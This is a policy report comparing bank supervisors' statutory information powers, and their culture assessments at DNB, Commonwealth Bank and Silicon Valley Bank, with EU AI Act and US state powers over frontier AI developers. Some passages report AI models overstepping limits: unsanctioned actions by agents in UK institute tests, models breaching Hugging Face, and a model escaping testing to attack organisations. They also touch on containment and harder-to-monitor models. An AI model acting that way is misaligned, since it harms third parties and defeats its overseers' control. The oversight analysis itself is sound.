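# Statutory powers to compel information, documents and interviews from frontier AI developers

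## Supervisors, AI developers and the laws compared

A statutory power to compel information lets public officials make a company hand over documents, answer questions or admit inspectors. Bank supervisors hold wide powers of this kind, and in several countries they use them to judge how a bank's managers and staff behave around risk, as well as whether its accounts are sound. More recently, lawmakers in the European Union and some US states have required frontier AI developers to disclose information. These are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The new laws give officials only some of a bank supervisor's powers. The missing powers matter most for finding out things a company does not write down, such as how its people treat a risk when a launch date is close.

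### Supervision and investigation

Supervision is continuing oversight of a company by officials who may gather non-public information without first suspecting a breach, and who use judgement in acting on it. An investigation is an inquiry into a suspected breach or a specified matter, and it usually opens with a formal step. Wills makes the same distinction in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, writing that supervisors reach a company's non-public information "outside the normal investigatory process". They read internal documents, observe meetings and talk to employees at all levels, and then choose between informal guidance, a demand for changes and formal enforcement. In practice, supervision relies on the possibility of investigation. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that a supervisor has leverage in a negotiation because a deeper inquiry,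 and then a punishment, can follow.

Banking shows why a regulator with plenty of rules might still want supervisors. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, contrasts a bank with a polluting factory, whose emissions an environmental agency can measure. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failing, so regulators write rules about things they can measure, such as the capital a bank holds to absorb losses. A bank can obey such a rule while its risk of failing grows.

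Silicon Valley Bank, which US regulators closed on 10 March 2023, had mostly complied with the rules, so an investigator looking for a breach would have had little to investigate. Its reported capital ratios stood well above the legal minimum because the rules for banks of its size let it leave out losses on bonds it had not sold. The post of chief risk officer was vacant for most of the year before the failure. When the bank's own models gave unfavourable results for liquidity and interest-rate risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions and continued the same practices. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a redder flag. Supervisors had access to the bank's records and staff and could object to what they found even if no rule had been broken. This gave them the chance to catch warning signs that no rule covered, but they were slow to act even on the problems they identified.

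### Safety culture

Altering a risk model to get a better answer is the sort of conduct people mean by a company's culture. Safety culture is the shared habits, beliefs and incentives that shape how people in an organisation treat risk when no rule settles the matter. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes it as a frame of permission that allows a junior pilot or operator to override a senior one when safety demands it. The paper also discusses the scholar Susan Silbey's objection to engineers treating culture like an operating system that somebody can install. A company cannot hand over its culture on request, so an official has to infer it from many small pieces of evidence about what people did and what happened to them afterwards. A culture assessment is a structured attempt to do this, using documents, surveys, interviews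 and observation.

Many developers already publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. These policies state what a company intends to do and give an assessor something to hold it to, but they are poor evidence of what the company routinely does.

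*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) illustrates the limits of assessing a company from the text of its framework. One company scored 75% for strong risk culture because its framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. The score is based only on that statement. In the same passage, the company says that interviews with its engineering teams reveal early warning signs and internal safety practices, and that its quantitative evaluations supplement these findings. Outside readers have no access to the interviews and cannot tell whether they took place.

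The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares the safety practices of leading developers, found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, so some readers will discount its criticism. It is harder to discount the narrower finding that the institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. Whether anyone can stop a launch, and whether anyone ever has, is central to safety culture, and the public record does not show even who has the formal power to do so at Google DeepMind.

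Test scores have a different limitation, which is that they describe the model and are not a reliable measure of how careful its developer was. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced AI, ran a series of cybersecurity tests on AI agents. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are fairly precise, but they describe two models under unusual conditions, because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. They do not show whether engineers at either company had seen such behaviour before, whom they told, or whether a release date moved.

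*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, draws the same lesson from the engineering of other hazardous systems. It would have auditors review a developer's internal analyses as well as raw evaluation results. They would also judge whether the developer looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident, because having a safety policy does not show that it does.

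### The bank regimes

The European Central Bank has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014, using joint teams of its own and national authorities' staff. An EU regulation empowers it to demand information, seek explanations from bank staff and inspect premises.

The Netherlands has gone furthest in examining the culture of financial firms. Its central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began to examine their behaviour and culture around 2011 and employed psychologists to do this. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, shares bank supervision with the central bank, the Bundesbank. The German Banking Act lets officials attend meetings of a bank's supervisory board, the body that oversees its management.

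In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, while the Financial Conduct Authority supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. Both get their main powers from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks. Each of the larger banks has a dedicated team of supervisors that monitors it continuously. Supervisors also rate banks, generally once a year, on six components, including the quality of management. This supervision is currently being cut back. Tarullo describes agency leaders who appear to favour a light touch and have sharply reduced supervisory resources. He also argues that supervisors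 should dictate how well a bank's governance performs, but not how it is designed. That limit bears on any attempt to supervise culture, and an official who thinks a company's habits are dangerous will sometimes find it hard to observe.

### The AI regimes

The EU AI Act of 2024 includes rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, have extra safety duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. It gathers information mainly through requests under Article 91 and model evaluations under Article 92. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

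The comparison includes three US state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar design, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

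The UK is unusual in having a prominent government testing body but no frontier AI law. The AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a research organisation within government, has no statutory power to obtain anything from a developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel companies to share models and that only legislation would change this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no statutory powers for model access, no mandatory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers.

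The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). By mid-October 2026 ministers had made none. The governing Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models' developers in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had not introduced a bill to do this.

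Voluntary access worked well until the White House objected. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, eWeek reported. Two months later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies review new models before British testers saw them, "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Trump administration then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing a Telegraph report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

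A British statute might not have prevented the episode. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. But the institute had no legal power to demand information from anyone, whereas the Prudential Regulation Authority can routinely demand it from a foreign bank's British subsidiary.

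### Four ways a regulator learns things

Under these laws, information reaches officials in a few ways. One is mandatory reporting, where the law fixes in advance what a company must disclose and when, and the company files without being asked. Banks report their capital this way, as developers in California do serious incidents. Reporting takes the regulator little effort and treats every company alike, but it captures only what the drafters thought of. For example, after regulators made banks hold capital against committed credit lines, Tarullo heard of banks offering formally uncommitted lines with an informal assurance that they would honour them. Banks do not formally report uncommitted lines, so a regulator needs somebody inside the bank to notice the practice.

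Some powers require a company to respond to requests that an official chooses. These include demands for documents, written questions and compulsory interviews. Article 91 of the AI Act is one such power. The official can follow up on a strange reply, which no reporting form allows. However, the company still selects and words its response, and an official who does not know that a memo exists may never ask for it.

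Officials may also observe a company directly. A bank supervisor, for example, can enter the premises, go through files and systems and, in some countries, sit in on a board meeting. The power to evaluate models under Article 92 is similar, except that officials examine the model. Direct observation removes the company's control over wording, but people who know an official is in the room may still behave better than usual.

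Finally, people volunteer information. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs how they had left over safety concerns, and that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind faced questions about that evidence the same day. Such testimony can include things no document does, such as who objected to a decision and how they suffered for it. The law can protect people who speak and give them a place to report their concerns, but it cannot decide when they come forward or make them typical of their colleagues. Developers also lend models to the AI Security Institute voluntarily, so the UK relies on goodwill for nearly everything it learns.

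Silicon Valley Bank shows how much a regulator's knowledge can depend on the route by which information arrives. The bank's own reports gave regulators its capital ratios, which looked healthy. A direct question could have established why it had no chief risk officer. An official had to compare the bank's models before and after to learn that it had rewritten their assumptions. Somebody would have had to tell officials whether anyone inside had protested. An assessor of safety culture at an AI developer has to deal with the same range of evidence. Which of these routes does that assessor need, and which does AI law provide?

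## How bank supervisors assess culture, and the powers each step uses

The Dutch central bank (DNB) combines these routes when it assesses the culture of a financial firm. It began this work after concluding from the financial crisis that it could not learn enough about the people in charge from figures and rules. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, DNB's 2015 book for supervisors elsewhere, sets out the method step by step. DNB reports having done 52 assessments by then, although its breakdown adds up to 54 (20 at banks, 17 at insurers, 11 at pension funds and 6 at trust offices).

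Article 3:17 of the Dutch Financial Supervision Act requires a bank to run its business in a controlled and sound way. DNB interprets that duty, together with European governance guidelines, as covering behaviour. Under the guidelines, for example, a supervisory board should challenge the managers it oversees, and DNB concludes that it needs psychological as well as legal methods to check whether this happens. The duty gives DNB a standard for judging a bank, but DNB still has to collect the evidence. It describes its inspections as mandatory, yet a legal demand helps an inspector much more at some steps than at others.

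DNB looks for patterns in how a group makes decisions, leads, communicates and interacts that could lead to financial trouble, such as a dominant chief executive whom nobody contradicts. It does not prescribe an ideal culture.

### Choosing what to examine

Concerns raised in regular supervision often prompt an assessment. One mid-sized firm had a history of integrity problems that continued even after a fine. Its regular supervisors could not make sense of its staff's behaviour, so they asked the behaviour specialists for help.

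The inspectors begin by reviewing the firm's business model, committees, incentives, staff satisfaction surveys and past evaluations, and form a hypothesis. At one large institution, supervisors could not tell whether the management board or the supervisory board was really in charge, so they concentrated on the supervisory board. The inspectors then pick one strategic decision, such as a merger or a new product, and follow it through the later steps. This lets them compare the minutes with what each director remembers. At a frontier AI developer, an obvious choice would be the release of a model after a disputed safety test.

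Little of this requires a new legal demand, because the regular supervisors already hold much of the material. An investigator who arrives after an incident does not have that material, and would have to choose which decision to examine using only public statements and whatever the company handed over.

Before collecting more information, the team meets the management board to explain its assumptions. DNB prefers a meeting to a letter because it thinks people only get over their suspicion of inspectors face to face.

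### Documents and self-assessments

The team reads board minutes, scenario plans and analyses of strengths and weaknesses for the chosen decision, along with information about the directors' expertise and independence. These papers predate the assessment, so nobody wrote them to answer the inspectors' questions. They show who formally made the decision and what information the board had. A specific power to demand information, such as the European Central Bank's, fits this step best.

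Each board member also completes a self-assessment, with questions on matters such as their social skills and how far they reflect on their own conduct. The self-assessments show how each director sees the board, and problems that several directors mention become topics for the interviews. Some directors have replied with a curriculum vitae or a letter saying that they did not understand the questions. DNB generally insists on a proper answer. It suspects that many directors owe their careers to technical ability and are not used to examining themselves. A regulator with a power to put written questions could compel a reply, but not necessarily one that answers the questions properly.

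### Interviews, surveys and the boardroom

Interviews are central to DNB's method. At banks and insurers, its team talks to members of both boards and to staff, sometimes including people in risk control and audit. Interviewers work from prepared questions but can follow up anything unexpected, and they keep verbatim notes. They ask people what part they were supposed to play in a decision and what part they actually played. In interviews with one board, the word "respect" came up so often that inspectors asked every director what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still getting to know one another and were too polite to criticise each other plainly. DNB treated this as a risk, and board minutes would have been unlikely to reveal it.

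A law can require a bank's staff to explain themselves to a supervisor, but DNB's experience suggests that this produces less information than one might expect. Insiders usually hold back until they trust the inspectors, and DNB attributes some of this reserve to the inspection being mandatory. DNB also reports that people often end up disclosing more than they intended. That is the inspectors' own impression, and outsiders cannot check it because the reports to firms are confidential.

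An employee survey covers many more people than interviews do, at every level of the firm. It can show whether staff share the board's opinion of how managers behave, which a few dozen interviews cannot. The inspectors need the firm's help to reach its employees. Even if the law obliges the firm to give it, frank answers depend on the employees' consent.

The survey also offsets a weakness in the rest of the method. *De Nederlandsche Bank*, a profile by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, notes that Dutch supervisors focus heavily on boards and senior managers and spend less time on how culture develops among staff lower down. This could be a serious gap at an AI developer if the people who run safety tests work several levels below the board.

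DNB calls its observation of board meetings controversial. This is the only step at which supervisors see the behaviour directly rather than through accounts of it. Two supervisors attend and focus more on the manner of the discussion than on its content. They note who speaks and for how long, how others react, and whether the chair lets dissenters speak. In some meetings one or two people dominated, and in others the board made decisions with hardly any debate.

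The chief executive of the insurer Aegon told a Dutch magazine that the meeting DNB observed felt normal within minutes. He may not have known whether his colleagues were holding back, and DNB accepts that one meeting cannot support a major conclusion. It usually observes the board late in an inspection, to test a view it has already formed. Germany gives officials a statutory right to attend. Officials without such a right need an invitation or a duty to cooperate broad enough to cover board meetings.

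### From evidence to feedback

Each interviewer first sorts the findings alone, so that colleagues do not influence one another too early. The team then compares results and accepts a pattern only if several instruments support it. Supervisors from outside the team question the reasoning. Some of them come from the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets, the country's other financial supervisor. The team settles on a rating of red, orange or green, and outsiders challenge it once more. These steps require no access to the bank, only trained staff and colleagues who have time to challenge their conclusions.

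DNB presents its conclusions to the board in person and confronts it with the patterns it has found. Feedback starts with cooperation, but DNB can use formal powers if needed. The board's reaction is further evidence for the rating. If directors cannot recognise or question their own risky behaviour, the rating is red, and DNB applies pressure and turns to formal action. With an orange rating it relies mainly on argument, and with a green rating it confirms what works. In some cases the process led to the dismissal of board members.

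More than half of the boards that DNB assessed in the first five years had serious cultural problems. DNB chose firms partly because it was already worried about them, so the figure is not representative of the whole sector. A consultancy that evaluated the programme spoke to board members at nine institutions and to outside experts, and reported that they valued the programme. This is evidence that firms will tolerate this kind of scrutiny, but it does not establish that the scrutiny made them safer. DNB's later review, *Moving from reflex to reflection*, covers examinations at 19 banks over the eight years after the first five, and particular concerns also prompted most of these examinations.

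### The Commonwealth Bank inquiry

Australia applied similar techniques to a single bank on a larger scale, and published the result. On 28 August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, announced an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had been through a series of scandals, including charging customers for financial advice they never received and breaching money-laundering rules. APRA appointed a panel of three: its former chair John Laker, the company director Jillian Broadbent and the former competition regulator Graeme Samuel.

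The inquiry had a thin legal basis. In an Australian trade magazine editorial, *Putting the CBA probe in context*, Taylor (2017) traced it to section 11(1) of the APRA Act, which lets APRA do anything "necessary or convenient" for its functions. Banking Day's *CBA left no wriggle room when APRA panel ask* instead cited section 11B of the Banking Act 1959, which describes APRA's remit over banks. Both provisions are general, and neither by itself obliges a bank to hand anything over. The bank's chairman and chief executive promised full cooperation, and the bank paid the costs. Taylor objected that APRA was agreeing the terms of reference with the bank it was about to examine, and predicted a gentle outcome.

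The panel nonetheless obtained a great deal. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, list their evidence:

- more than 10,000 documents that the bank "voluntarily produced", including board papers, emails and personnel data
- over 90 interviews with current and former directors and staff, 15 of them one-to-one sessions between the panel and directors or top executives
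- 11 further interviews about culture with members of the executive committee
- 11 confidential focus groups, with around 110 managers chosen at random
- a 61-question survey of nearly 10,000 staff, about 6,000 of whom replied

The fieldwork took a sizeable team. The report names 13 current and former APRA staff, six consultants from the firm Oliver Wyman, and a group of international specialists. Another nine consultants supported the six from Oliver Wyman.

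APRA had described the bank as well capitalised and financially sound when it announced the inquiry. The panel concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". It identified four cultural traits: the bank was complacent, it reacted to risks only once they had become obvious, it did not learn from mistakes, and it was so collegial that people rarely challenged one another. Staff too readily excused bad results by pointing to good intentions. The system for managing operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice". The panel made 35 recommendations.

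Relying on consent left one gap in the evidence. For many of the bank's own repair programmes, the panel asked for detailed project plans, risk registers and budgets but did not receive them. Laker and colleagues treated this as a sign of poor planning. They may have been right, but a panel relying on goodwill cannot tell a company that has no plan from one that prefers not to show it. A legal demand with a penalty for a false answer would make this easier.

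When APRA (2018) released the report on 1 May 2018, it also accepted an enforceable undertaking from the bank. A court can enforce this promise, which made the remedy more binding than the inquiry. Changing the bank took much longer than identifying its problems. In January 2026 the bank received another outside assessment of whether its improvements would last, Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026).

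### Ample access at Silicon Valley Bank

The Commonwealth Bank panel learned a great deal with little legal force behind it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had ample access but used it poorly, and the Federal Reserve reviewed its own role within weeks of the bank's failure. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review, staff who had not directly supervised the bank wrote it between 13 March and 28 April 2023, with full access to supervisory records and internal communications. They warned that they had written it quickly and with hindsight.

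Supervisors found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank but did not respond to them adequately. From 2019 the Federal Reserve issued 54 supervisory findings, or formal notices of problems to fix, to the bank's parent company, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reports that supervisors rated the bank's governance satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly observing weaknesses. A letter to the bank, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, described management as "reactive as opposed to proactive" on some risks. The reviewers thought the problems in that letter could have led supervisors to consider a lower management rating. Laker's panel had criticised the Commonwealth Bank's managers in almost the same words and made that criticism a central finding.

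The review's explanation concerns the supervisors' own culture. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describe a policy shift that emphasised reducing the burden on firms and increased the burden of proof on supervisors. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, highlights passages in which staff told the reviewers that having to gather more evidence had delayed findings and sometimes stopped action altogether. The Federal Reserve (2023) put the bank's board and managers first among the causes, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew.

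A change of policy is probably only part of the answer. Tarullo observes that the supervisory shortcomings at the three sizeable banks that failed that spring continued under agency leaders appointed by both parties. He argues that US supervision is prone to periodic failure even when its leaders want it to be strict. The risks inside a bank are hard to see, so agency heads struggle to judge whether their examiners are doing good work. They respond by standardising what examiners do, which can discourage the judgement supervision exists to provide and burden banks with pointless demands. He thinks modest reforms would help only slightly and suggests that AI tools may eventually do more.

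This problem is likely to be worse for culture than for capital, because an examiner can prove that a capital ratio is too low but must always rely on interpretation to find that directors defer to their chief executive. APRA's *Enforcement Strategy Review* (2019) acknowledges that APRA hesitated to take formal action over behaviour for this reason, and let firms take a long time to fix such problems. A body supervising AI developers' safety culture would also be tempted to wait for proof.

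### Do unused powers secure cooperation?

Laker's panel got its documents without compulsion, and DNB prefers dialogue to orders. One explanation is that companies cooperate because they know the regulator could force them to, so formal powers are effective even when regulators rarely use them. If so, how often a regulator uses a power is a poor measure of its value.

US banking history offers some support for the idea that leverage produces cooperation. Tarullo recounts that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency originally had few remedies short of closing a bank. Its examiners could use that threat to demand safer practices even where the existing ones were lawful, but they had no legal response to a bank that ignored them while meeting every statutory requirement. Congress later added milder sanctions, including orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and fines in 1978. Tarullo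 also thinks that banks can be considerably more diligent about supervisors' complaints when they need approval for a merger. His account draws on long experience rather than measurement.

APRA has more direct evidence, and it is mixed. APRA made very limited use of its formal powers between 2013 and 2018, and most of its supervisors considered firms generally cooperative. About half of the supervisors feared that more enforcement would make it harder to get information. Regulators elsewhere told APRA that a credible threat of enforcement improves their dealings with firms, provided the firms see the regulator as fair. Those regulators run enforcement programmes, so their views deserve some caution.

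The review also attributed APRA's restraint to having lost several cases and to worries about cost. One member of staff described a belief that APRA should use coercive powers only if it was certain to win. At times APRA kept using informal methods even when a firm was not cooperating. The review concluded that treating enforcement as a last resort had weakened the threat on which the informal methods relied. An observer therefore cannot tell from a low number of formal actions alone whether companies are cooperative or the regulator is timid.

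Commonwealth Bank's openness does not settle whether powers produce cooperation either. The bank was under intense public pressure, and Taylor notes that the government was presenting the inquiry as a better option than a royal commission, which would have had far stronger investigative powers. Britain's AI Security Institute has no compulsory powers, yet developers still give it models, so companies evidently cooperate for several reasons. The evidence supports the narrower claim that powers encourage cooperation when companies believe the regulator will use them. Even then, DNB's interviews suggest that legal force is better at getting people to attend a meeting than at getting them to speak candidly.

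The table below sets out the access that each step needs, drawing on Dutch practice and the Commonwealth Bank inquiry.

| Assessment step | What it adds | Access needed | What the access rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a subject and a key decision | One event to trace through the other evidence | Files from regular supervision | Continuing supervision; no new demand |
| Reading documents | What people knew and recorded at the time | Minutes, plans, emails and personnel data | Specific power to demand documents; consent at Commonwealth Bank |
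| Self-assessment | How each director sees the board | Written answers from individuals | Power to put questions, or a duty to cooperate; honest reflection is voluntary |
| Interviews | Motives and informal influence | Conversations with directors, executives and staff | Power to question, or consent; candour depends on trust |
| Focus groups | How managers below the top experience the culture | Confidential sessions with randomly chosen managers | Consent at Commonwealth Bank |
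| Staff survey | How widely employees share a view | The company's help in reaching its employees | Duty to cooperate, or consent, for the company; consent for employees |
| Observing a board meeting | Behaviour at first hand | A seat in the room | Statutory right to attend in some countries; otherwise a duty to cooperate or an invitation |
| Analysis and challenge | Whether a pattern holds across sources | None beyond the evidence already collected | No power; trained staff and independent colleagues |
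| Feedback and follow-up | Whether leaders accept criticism and change | Meetings with the board and later evidence of change | Cooperation at first; formal powers if the board resists |

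## Demanding documents and written answers

Laker's panel at the Commonwealth Bank could only ask for documents, but officials with a statutory power can demand them. The EU has given the AI Office such a power over providers of general-purpose models, and the office first used it in August 2026. As written, the power resembles a bank supervisor's, and neither depends on suspicion of a breach. But a bank supervisor can send demands to more people and for more purposes, which matters a good deal to anyone trying to learn about a company's culture.

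### What bank supervisors can demand

Article 10 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) lets the European Central Bank (ECB) require "all information that is necessary" for its supervisory tasks. The ECB can send a demand to a bank, the holding companies in the bank's group, people who belong to any of these companies, and firms that do outsourced work for them. It could therefore put a written question to a named risk officer or to the contractor that runs the bank's computer systems.

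The ECB can demand any information it needs for its tasks, even if it suspects no wrongdoing. Those tasks include making sure that banks have robust governance arrangements, and minutes that record how directors discussed a risk clearly help with that. The ECB can also demand information at regular intervals and in a set format, so a supervisor who finds a useful set of figures can have it sent every quarter. People bound by professional secrecy must still answer, and do not breach that duty by doing so. If the ECB formally decides to open an investigation, Article 11 also lets its staff examine books and records and take copies.

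In the UK, section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Prudential Regulation Authority or the Financial Conduct Authority require a firm, by written notice, to provide information or produce documents that the regulator reasonably requires for its functions under the Act. Again, no suspicion is necessary. A notice can also go to people connected with the firm, including other companies in its group and its current or former officers, employees and agents. The regulator may identify documents individually or by description, so it can ask for every paper that a risk committee saw about a certain product without knowing which papers exist.

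British banks also have to volunteer information. The Prudential Regulation Authority's Fundamental Rule 7 requires a firm to be open with its regulators and to disclose anything about itself of which the authority would reasonably expect notice. The Financial Conduct Authority has a very similar principle. If a bank keeps quiet about a damning internal review, the regulator can punish it even if no official asked for the review.

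Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code lets examiners of national banks thoroughly examine all of a bank's affairs, and the other federal banking agencies have comparable powers. Examiners usually send a list of the records they want before they arrive, but they can request more after seeing the first batch. Examinations follow a regular cycle, at least yearly for larger banks, so they need no triggering event. This access suits problems like Silicon Valley Bank's altered risk models.

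### Article 91 step by step

The AI Office's power formally belongs to the European Commission. The consolidated text, on the Commission's *Article 91* page, has five short paragraphs.

Before sending a request, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Article 91 does not define what form this takes. Officials who do not know how a company organises itself could use the dialogue to find out which committees approve a release and who keeps the minutes, and then write a more precise request. Like the Dutch central bank's opening meetings, a dialogue might also reduce suspicion, but it would give the company advance notice of what officials are interested in.

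The Commission may then request the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. Article 53 covers matters such as technical documentation and copyright. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

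This necessity test is similar to the ECB's but has a narrower purpose. The ECB must need information for its supervisory tasks, which include judging a bank's governance. The Commission must need it to assess compliance, so an official must be able to name the duty a document relates to. Suppose managers at a developer ridiculed a researcher who wanted to delay a launch. Officials could learn a lot about the company's culture from the emails, but to demand them the Commission would have to connect them to a duty such as mitigating systemic risks.

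A request can also start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. If the panel submits a properly reasoned request, the Commission may choose to ask a provider for information that is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. One of these tasks is to alert the AI Office to systemic risks, so the panel might obtain information about a danger even if nobody can yet say which duty the provider has neglected.

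Every request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article sets no standard deadline, so the Commission can choose one to fit the request.

The provider or its representative must answer. A company answers through the people authorised to represent it by law or by its statutes. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but it remains fully responsible for what they supply. Unlike the ECB's list, Article 91 does not include individual employees or outside contractors, so the AI Office cannot use it to send questions to the head of a safety team, a firm that tested the model, or the cloud company whose computers ran it.

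Separate self-assessments, like those the Dutch central bank collects, show where directors disagree, but a company's answer to an Article 91 request will normally be a single account approved by its lawyers. If the safety team and the product team remember a launch differently, officials are unlikely to find out unless they also ask for records that each team made at the time.

### Simple requests and binding decisions

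Under Article 67 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, the Commission can seek information through a simple request or a formal decision. A platform risks a fine if it gives a false answer to a simple request, but not if it fails to reply. If the Commission adopts a decision, the platform must reply, may be penalized if it doesn't, and can challenge the decision in court. The Commission can also question other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, including the platform's auditors.

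Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". On a plain reading, a developer must answer the first request it receives.

The AI Office's practice looks more like the older law. Its first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, reports that if a company does not respond, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one as well.

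The Commission may have reused a familiar procedure or wanted to begin gently. Either way, a developer that ignored a first request could point to the title and say that it understood a "simple" request to be voluntary, as it would be under the Digital Services Act. The wording of Article 91 counts against this reading, as does the news agency report in Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which describes the requests as binding. The dispute would probably delay the Commission by one round of letters, which could matter if it wants information before a model's release.

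### The first requests

According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. He describes the office's approach before that date as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but she did not name them. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. In an interview published in October, she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, Inside IT reported.

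Reports often mention that more than 30 companies received requests. Euractiv links this number to questions about copyright, which went to developers that had not published the required form about their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Probably far fewer companies had to answer questions about safety.

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Virkkunen had earlier told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models, both physically and against cyberattack, from theft by people or an AI. On external evaluation, the Commission was asking how much access developers give outside evaluators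 and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The third subject is how developers monitor a model's use after release.

The question about outside recommendations comes closest to addressing a developer's culture. A developer could answer with a page describing its review process, which would reveal little, or with a list of the recommendations it had received, including the date of each decision, who made it and the reasons for any refusal. The list would let officials see whether the company tends to accept advice only when it is easy to act on. Which answer they receive depends largely on how precisely they word the question.

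Two incidents made the requests more urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report, which The Next Web had not verified, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

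If that is right, it suggests that a regulator of AI developers may not be able to rely on goodwill alone, since the AI Office needed to use its power even though both companies were willing to cooperate. This doesn't mean the companies were hiding something. People who volunteer documents have to guess what an official wants, and the AI Office may not have been specific until it wrote a formal request.

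According to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since requested additional information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

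The question about changed practices is partly about culture, specifically whether a company learns from its mistakes. Documents can help answer it if officials check their dates. A new containment rule is better evidence of learning if engineers wrote it the week after an incident than if the company's lawyers wrote it the week after the Commission's letter.

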